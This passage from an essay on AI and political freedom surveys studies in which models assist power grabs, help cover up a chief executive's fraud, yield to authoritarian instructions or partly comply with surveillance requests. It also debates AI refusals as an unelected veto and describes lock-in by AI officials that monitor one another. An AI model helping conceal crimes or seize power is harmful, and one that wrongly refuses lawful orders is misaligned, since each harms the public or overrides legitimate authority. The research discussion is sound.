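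*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, sent 24 American and Chinese models 576 requests for help in changing who holds power. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to take power from someone without gaining it, and 23.6% of requests to take someone's power for oneself. In this last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. A low refusal rate is not a scandal in itself, because the requests specified no illegal methods and some described ordinary ambitions, such as winning a promotion at a superior's expense. But the models still helped with most of the requests to take power from a society.

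Martorell and colleagues also found that models refused requests from AI agents more often than the same requests from humans. For power grabs, the odds of refusal were roughly double. This tendency would be useful in an office where machines instruct other machines, although an agent could claim to be human.

Models are easier to sway when their instructions appear to come from a superior. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put AI agents in a scenario where a chief executive orders them to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in all ten runs, Grok 4 in five, and DeepSeek V3.2 in one. *AuAu* (2026) reports that a simple authoritarian instruction placed before the conversation greatly increased authoritarian answers, and that only 2 of 17 models resisted it. In an automated agency, the people in charge would write such instructions.

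Models can also help with requests they partly refuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that ChatGPT complied least with requests about disinformation and censorship, but still complied with 8 of 18. In one case it declined to help suppress dissidents, then outlined how a system for doing so would work. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) found that most of 17 models would assist authoritarian states' foreign influence campaigns at least some of the time.

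### Slow governments and fast companies

Governments may automate too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department whose model identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. American agencies listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in 2023, most of which sorted data or advised officials. None was an agent doing varied, complex work on its own.

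That delay protects liberty in ordinary offices and gives legislators time to write rules. It is less reassuring about armies and intelligence services, which compete with foreign rivals and were using Claude by 2024. A coup also needs only a few obedient units, so slow adoption in the rest of the civil service would not prevent one.

Companies may be the greater danger. Carvalho expects that AI firms could absorb much of the energy and logistics industries, form partnerships with the security services, and punish a country by withdrawing AI it has come to depend on. Their owners would have little reason to support an income for people whose labour they no longer needed. Carvalho therefore proposes competition policy as the main remedy. An army with several suppliers is less exposed to one company's hidden loyalties. But competition also lets an official who is refused look for another model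 that will obey, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic would not change its terms.

AI could also strengthen citizens against the state. Cheap legal advice would help people sue officials, courts could reduce their backlogs, and privacy tools could adapt to new methods of surveillance. Bullock and colleagues hope that personal AI agents will bargain with government agencies for citizens. So far, though, models give less help where people need it most. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that ten commercial models refused 14% of requests for material criticising governments and leaders in permissive countries, but 34% in restrictive ones. The Board tested the models through American companies' services from an Australian internet address, so no local censor was blocking the answers.

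### A veto nobody elected

A model that refuses officials' orders is itself exercising power. Hall illustrates this objection with a request to streamline content moderation, which might come from a legitimate agency or from a censor. The model often lacks the context to tell which. If it refuses anyway, a private company's training choices override an elected government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking such a veto over military operations.

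The comparison with soldiers supports part of this objection. A soldier who disobeys can face a court martial, where judges decide whether the order was lawful. A model refuses because of training decisions that a company made months earlier and may not have published, and no hearing follows.

Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has an independent 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If 100 robots run the same model, which also has a 10% chance of refusing, and they always give the same answer, the chance that all of them obey is 90%. If the model wrongly refuses a lawful order, all 100 robots refuse it. The true gap is smaller because real soldiers influence one another and real copies sometimes differ, but a single model is still a poor substitute for many people making their own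 judgments.

An AI system's refusal only delays an order while trained people can still do the job. An officer whose drone will not fire can give the order to a pilot, who can judge it afresh. Once no pilots are left, the machine's refusal becomes a veto, but that is also when the public most needs it to refuse unlawful orders. Governments could avoid much of this dilemma by keeping enough people in their armed forces, police and agencies to carry out lawful orders that a model rejects and to refuse unlawful ones that it would accept. Those people would be expensive, and a government whose rivals had fully automated would find it hard to keep them.

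## Freedom in a post-human future

Human staff in armies and offices protect liberty only while they can judge what the machines are doing. If AIs, enhanced people or uploaded minds think far better than present humans, human supervisors may no longer be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. Someone would still have to govern these more capable minds, and something would have to limit whoever governed them.

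### A single authority for the world

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another. A democratic singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal state does now.

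The case for a singleton is that it could solve problems that separate states may not be able to. Suppose two countries are developing a dangerous technology, and each can be careful or rush. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each country.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A rushes | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by rushing. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each when they could have had 3. If an authority fined any country 2 points for rushing, A would do better by being careful. It would get 3 instead of 2 if B was careful, and 0 instead of −1 if B rushed. Bostrom has several such problems in mind, including arms races and a scramble for space that wastes its resources.

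Enforcing the fine would take much less power than a singleton has. An inspectorate whose only power was to punish rushing would be enough, and states have sometimes cooperated without even that. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But industry soon found affordable substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a government that gave up the most powerful AI would sacrifice far more.

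Bostrom acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today a badly run state may lose people, trade or wars to better-run states, and its citizens can see how others live. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* similarly argues that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. A good singleton might reduce this danger by preserving different societies within it, but those societies would depend on its restraint.

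Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to nation states to international bodies. But the trend is less steady than that suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

### How dictatorships have ended

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a dictatorship could last indefinitely. He studies governments that tried to remake human nature, including those of Russia, Germany and China, which killed more than 100 million civilians. Hitler's regime ended because it lost a war. The Soviet and Maoist regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. Khrushchev denounced Stalin within three years, and Deng Xiaoping began opening China's economy a little over two years after Mao's death.

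In a 2005 summary on Econlib, Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime's survival depends on succession. As long as freer countries exist, future leaders who learn about the outside world may lose faith in the system, but a regime that keeps them ignorant falls behind its rivals. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and wondered why people there lived better than Soviet citizens.

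Technology or politics could remove each of the causes that have ended or softened dictatorships:

| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat by another state | Germany in 1945 | A world government, or one state's overwhelming lead in AI |
| Less committed successors | The Soviet Union after Stalin | Leaders who live for centuries, or reliable tests of loyalty |
| Comparison with freer countries | East Germans watching West German television | The disappearance of freer countries |
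| Soldiers and officials who refuse | Leipzig in 1989 | Automated police and armies |

Longer lives would keep a committed ruler in office, but would not prevent a coup or a change of mind. North Korea shows that a regime can manage succession without new technology. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without the regime softening much. As Caplan's dilemma predicts, the country has become far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make conquest unlikely.

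The careers organisation 80,000 Hours sees more obstacles. According to its *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more (quoted on Econlib, 2008). In his chapter, he lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one remains. He admits that these are guesses. Together they imply that he thinks a single world state has at most about a one-in-five chance of forming, since a fifth of 25% is 5%.

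They also imply that nearly all the danger comes from the kind of institution Bostrom hopes could prevent wars and races. Caplan warns that turning to world government for protection against other catastrophes may lead to a worse one.

### Values that never change

Caplan's dictators are people who rely on other people. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider rule by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work that people can. *What is lock-in* gives Riedel's definition, in which an AGI singleton with stable values has locked those values in. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve and pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions:

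1. An institution records its aims digitally and in great detail. It can also store digital minds that understand these aims, and start fresh copies of them to settle disputed cases.
2. Computers compare many copies of the record and repair any that differ.
3. AIs that want what the institution wants do its work. They check one another, and the institution can restore the originals if their values drift.
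4. The institution has uncontested economic and military power, so nobody can conquer it. It spreads out so that no natural disaster can destroy it.

The second step is the most secure. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and computers then restore all three to the majority version. The record is lost only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, a chance of about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must be corrupted, a chance of about 0.001%. Churches and constitutions lack this protection because every generation has to learn their principles from fallible people. But an attacker who can alter one copy may be able to alter them all.

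The third step assumes that developers can give an AI exactly the values they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. An institution that made a small mistake at the start would preserve it along with everything else, locking in values nobody chose.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), point out that no institution in history has had such dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible for an institution that became dominant, so this criticism is more about how likely lock-in is than whether it is possible.

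Finnveden and colleagues also describe a peaceful route, in which groups with different values agree on a compromise and build AIs to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib wonder why anyone would prefer this to contracts, elections and laws, which also bind people but for shorter periods. One plausible reason is fear of losing power. A majority that expects to lose the next election might want to make its values permanent, as might a ruler who distrusts the next generation.

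Some permanent rules, such as a ban on slavery, would be good. But if Europe's rulers had been able to lock in their values in 1700, they would probably have kept slavery.

### Markets and elections among superhuman minds

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think markets governed by democracies are the best system even for a civilisation of AIs and enhanced humans spread across many planets. They compare pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee how elections, welfare states and new kinds of work would reduce them.

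Their method is to take the usual arguments for each institution and ask whether future conditions would weaken them. Markets draw out knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, because buyers reveal it when they choose among goods at real prices. A superintelligent planner could process more data than any government has, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could get this knowledge without a market. They reach mixed conclusions about democracy:

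| Argument for democracy | In the far future |
|---|---|
| Many voters together judge better than a few | Weaker, because individuals will have better tools for prediction |
| Leaders who need many supporters provide public goods | Unchanged |
| Elections make promises to share wealth believable, which prevents revolution | Uncertain |
| Voters can remove bad rulers and reverse mistakes peacefully | Stronger, because bad policies could last longer without elections |
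| Groups with different values can compromise | Stronger, because there will be more kinds of minds |

The argument about public goods comes from a theory of how leaders stay in office. Suppose a leader has 100 billion dollars to spend on keeping power. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them 100 million dollars. An elected leader who needs 50 million voters can give each only 2,000 dollars, and would win more support by spending the money on clinics or clean air if each voter values these at more than 2,000 dollars.

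This works only if the leader has to accept the election result. For the third argument, Goldstein and Salib use a theory in which the rich first share power because they fear a revolt. Automation would weaken the leverage that strikes and riots gave industrial workers, so Goldstein and Salib's comparison with Marx's time leaves out much of what made reform happen.

They reply that cheap, powerful weapons might make citizens more dangerous to the state, and that AIs with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. Both could restrain a ruler, but such weapons are the danger that led Bostrom to consider surveillance of everyone, and the second possibility requires AIs that do not simply obey.

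Goldstein and Salib also reject the fear that governments living on taxes from AI would stop listening to citizens. That happens in oil states, they argue, because the state itself owns the oil. If citizens owned the AIs, the state would depend on their taxes and could not ignore a refusal to pay. But soldiers can seize a data centre more easily than they can confiscate a worker's skill. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that a democracy could easily expropriate a company that owned all the AI. If so, a dictator would have little to fear from owners who refused to pay.

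### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which society is safe from catastrophe and can work out what a good future would be before it makes permanent choices. MacAskill thinks this would be worth many centuries before people lock in values or settle other stars.

Goldstein and Salib ask who would enforce the pause. Even at 3% growth a year, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. Reflecting before radical change might therefore require holding back ordinary growth, and perhaps banning AI development and space settlement. If reflection only means that free people keep debating their values, it is already happening. If a superintelligence does the reflecting, society must either obey its conclusions, which is illiberal, or treat them as one more opinion, which may change little.

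This objection is strongest against a general pause. MacAskill's examples are irreversible actions, and a ban on claiming other star systems could leave most of the economy unrestricted. But the ban would have to bind every country and company able to launch a spacecraft, so it would still need a worldwide authority.

MacAskill has also proposed aiming for "viatopia", a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib test this with an example in which a small group of well-meaning people could seize power, with a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the maximum, while democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup yields only 10% on average because it usually fails, but it is the only option with any chance of reaching half the maximum. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option MacAskill's approach favours, and prefer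 choosing whichever institutions do best on average.

### Voters who can copy themselves

Goldstein and Salib concede that AI voters could break democracy. Copying an AI is cheap, and its maker may be able to choose its opinions, whereas raising a child takes years and parents cannot choose how the child will vote. If each copy had a vote and cost $10, someone with $1.55 billion could buy as many votes as Americans cast in the 2024 presidential election.

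They suggest several remedies. The law could deny the vote to AIs that merely carry out a particular person's wishes, since their votes would duplicate that person's. It could cap the total share of votes held by AIs, limit how many copies anyone may make, or require new AIs to vary in their opinions or hold basic liberal values. Many of these rules would have to go into a constitution so that ordinary majorities could not change them.

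Each remedy has a drawback. Somebody would have to inspect an AI to check whether its preferences were its own. A cap would keep AIs in a permanent minority, regardless of their number or interests. Requiring liberal values would let the state shape citizens' opinions before they first voted. An entrenched constitutional rule is a mild form of lock-in. Goldstein and Salib say the right choice depends partly on whether AIs have a wellbeing that matters morally.

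### The right to change one's body and mind

In a post-human society, people would also want to change themselves. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) describes transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek the continued evolution of human life beyond its present form through science and technology. It includes essays on two rights that transhumanists often claim, morphological freedom and cognitive liberty.

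Morphological freedom is the right to modify one's own body. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives it from the rights to live and to seek happiness. Both require freedom to act, and people cannot act freely unless they control their own bodies. Since people find happiness in different ways, that control has to include changing the body. It covers the brain too, because freedom of thought depends on freedom of brain activity. Others may not force or prevent a change, but they don't have to help with it.

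Sandberg regards protection against forced treatment as perhaps the most compelling reason to recognise the right. He imagines an official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including those who have made the disability part of who they are. A ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still accuse people who refused treatment of wasting public money. Sandberg adds that individuals may make mistakes as often as governments, but a government's mistake affects everyone. In his own country, Sweden, the authorities sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure.

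Cognitive liberty applies the same idea to the mind. Wrye Sententia holds that nobody should have to use drugs or devices that act on the brain, and that the state should not punish people for using them unless they harm others. An organisation she helped run supported Charles Sell, a dentist accused of fraud, whom the US government wanted to medicate by force so that he could stand trial. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed such forced medication only under strict conditions, including that no less intrusive treatment would work. Courts thus give some protection to people who refuse to have their minds altered, but drug laws prohibit many of the drugs people might choose to alter their own.

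A critic in The New Atlantis objects that both rights push liberalism to its "furthest logical extreme". Many transhumanists would accept that description. A more serious difficulty is that people may feel forced to change even if nobody forces them. An employer might hire only enhanced accountants, as many now hire only people with smartphones. Sandberg expects the price of enhancements to fall and a tolerant society to value those who refuse them, but neither would make such an employer hire an unenhanced accountant.

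Some changes would destroy the freedom that justifies the right to modify oneself, such as an implant that made someone permanently obedient, accepted in return for a salary. In his 2001 talk, Sandberg set aside changes to people's motives as a special case. His later *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* draws on the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, who distinguishes rights based on human nature, interests and autonomy. If the right to modify oneself rests on autonomy, it doesn't cover changes that undermine autonomy. A law could therefore forbid the obedience implant, but officials would have to decide which changes made people less autonomous, and could abuse that power against people whose beliefs they disliked.

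### Transhumanists and the state

Transhumanists broadly agree on individual rights but disagree about government. *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010) traces the dispute to the Enlightenment, when some philosophers hoped for progress through free debate and others through wise monarchs. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents would not say that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing system. These respondents were not necessarily all authoritarians, since some transhumanists distrust every government while others want better-qualified rulers.

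The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the second view furthest. In 2004 he proposed a superintelligence that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then gradually guide the world towards that. Another supporter, Michael Anissimov, argued that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved, so an AI built without selfish motives need not be corrupt.

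Hughes compares this to communist parties that claimed to know workers' true interests better than the workers did. The comparison is fair as far as disagreement goes, because Yudkowsky called it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated wishes. Critics would look just as silly if the machine had made a mistake. Anissimov's reply depends on developers giving an AI the right motives, which is also the weak point in the third step of the lock-in argument.

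In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, Hughes (2018) favors automating government while keeping it under democratic control. The paper proposes digital tools that would let citizens monitor officials and companies, tools that would help them debate and make decisions, and brain enhancements that would help them keep up. Simple versions of some of these tools exist. Kenyans have used the Ushahidi app to report election violence, and Helsinki publishes city decisions in a format that lets an app alert residents to the ones that concern them.

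Hughes thinks the state is withering as software replaces officials. He notes that the share of Americans in civilian federal jobs fell from 4.3% in the 1960s to 2%. But fewer officials can also mean fewer people able to refuse an order, so these figures do not show that the state has lost power. He recognises that elites and governments would get better brains and tools too. His plan therefore depends on citizens already having the freedom to investigate, publish and vote.

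The anarchist writer William Gillis rejects all these forms of government. In *Transhumanism Implies Anarchism* (2016), he argues that technology gives people more ways to act, which makes attack easier than defence. He predicts that a hobbyist will one day be able to make an apocalyptic virus in a garage. To stop this, a state would have to watch every communication and every machine that could make one. Since that would be totalitarian, Gillis concludes that transhumanists should abandon the state and rely on consent and an ethical culture.

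Gillis and Bostrom agree about much of the danger and about how much surveillance full control would take. Bostrom sees this as a reason to consider surveillance, while Gillis sees it as a reason to give up on control. Gillis's argument depends on control being all or nothing, but partial controls can work. Restrictions on plutonium and enriched uranium have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without cameras in every home.

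Gillis's own solution, an ethical culture, also has trouble with his example. If one hobbyist can kill millions, that culture has to persuade everybody. Gillis also notes that whenever anarchists won millions of followers, in Spain, Ukraine and Manchuria, the surrounding powers crushed them. A stateless society would need a way to protect itself from neighbouring states.

### People who stay as they are

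Many people may be unable or unwilling to enhance themselves. If more capable minds treated them well, they could be healthy, rich and free from interference. By the standard of non-domination, they might still be unfree, because their comfort would depend on the goodwill of beings they could neither resist nor fully understand.

Trade would give people some security. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up 10 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person cooks and the AI trades between 1 and 10 reports for each meal. Goldstein and Salib accept that human wages could stay high for this reason, but only while what AIs need most differs from what people need to survive.

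Suppose the land and electricity that support the cook could instead run another AI that produces 100 reports an hour, while the cook's work is worth at most 10 reports an hour. If the cook rents the land, the landlord will want to replace him with the AI. Something similar happened to horses in the United States, which owned no land and could not vote. Their numbers, counting mules, fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

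People own land and can vote, but their safety would depend on whether more capable minds respected those rights. Such minds might do so partly because they would also differ greatly in power from one another. If the stronger could take whatever they liked from the weaker, all but the strongest would be in danger, so most would have an interest in general laws that also protected humans. A single ruler with no rivals would not have this reason. For unenhanced people, a world with several centres of power may therefore be safer than one with a single benevolent ruler, even though it does less to prevent wars and races.

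Humans could also rely on AI advisers, as Hughes suggests, or enhance themselves enough to keep up. Advisers would need to be independent of the government they were checking. And if people could influence politics only after altering their brains, those who exercised their right to stay unchanged would lose much of their say in government.

### Digital minds

A digital mind may be an uploaded person, or an AI with experiences or interests of its own. Nobody knows whether any current AI has experiences or interests. If digital minds exist, whoever controls the computers they run on has powers over them that no jailer has had over a prisoner.

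- **Pausing.** A state could stop a critic's mind and restart it a century later. The critic would feel nothing, but would wake to find friends gone and the political argument long over.
- **Copying.** Interrogators could make 1,000 copies of a suspect and question each one differently. If each had an independent 1% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one would confess is over 99.99%. The right to silence would be almost worthless.
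- **Editing.** Officials could change a dissident's convictions and then truthfully report that the dissident now agreed with them. Any protection that depends on consent would fail.

The right not to change, as Sandberg describes it, would forbid editing a digital mind without its consent, and a similar rule could cover copying and pausing. Enforcing these rules would be hard because an altered mind may not remember that it was ever different, whereas a prisoner beaten by police has injuries to show. A digital mind would be safer if it could run on its own hardware or keep a copy of itself in another country, though the second protection would not exist in a world with only one government.

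A digital mind's freedom over its own body would also be harder to reconcile with democracy. An upload could modify or extend itself by making copies, but if each copy got a vote, an unlimited right to copy would let one upload outvote a nation. Some limit on copies or their votes seems unavoidable, though it could apply equally to every mind that can be copied.

Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights and duties to AIs that have goals of their own, because an AI with something to lose has a reason to obey the law, just as a person does. This argument does not depend on whether the AIs are conscious. The courts would need ways to tell one AI from another, settle disputes between AIs and protect them from abuse.

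The writer Tom Smith would avoid the problem by banning research aimed at making machines conscious. Hughes quotes Smith's warning that conscious AI rulers would leave people "slave-masters or slaves", and prefers a machinery of government with no consciousness or will of its own. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, so developers might create a conscious AI by accident, and inspectors would not know what to look for.

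How the law treats digital minds also affects lock-in. An institution that wanted to keep its values for millions of years would have to copy its AI officials, check their thoughts and restore them to an earlier version whenever they began to disagree. If those officials had interests, laws protecting digital minds would forbid much of this. Such laws would make permanent rule harder as long as a court outside the institution could enforce them.
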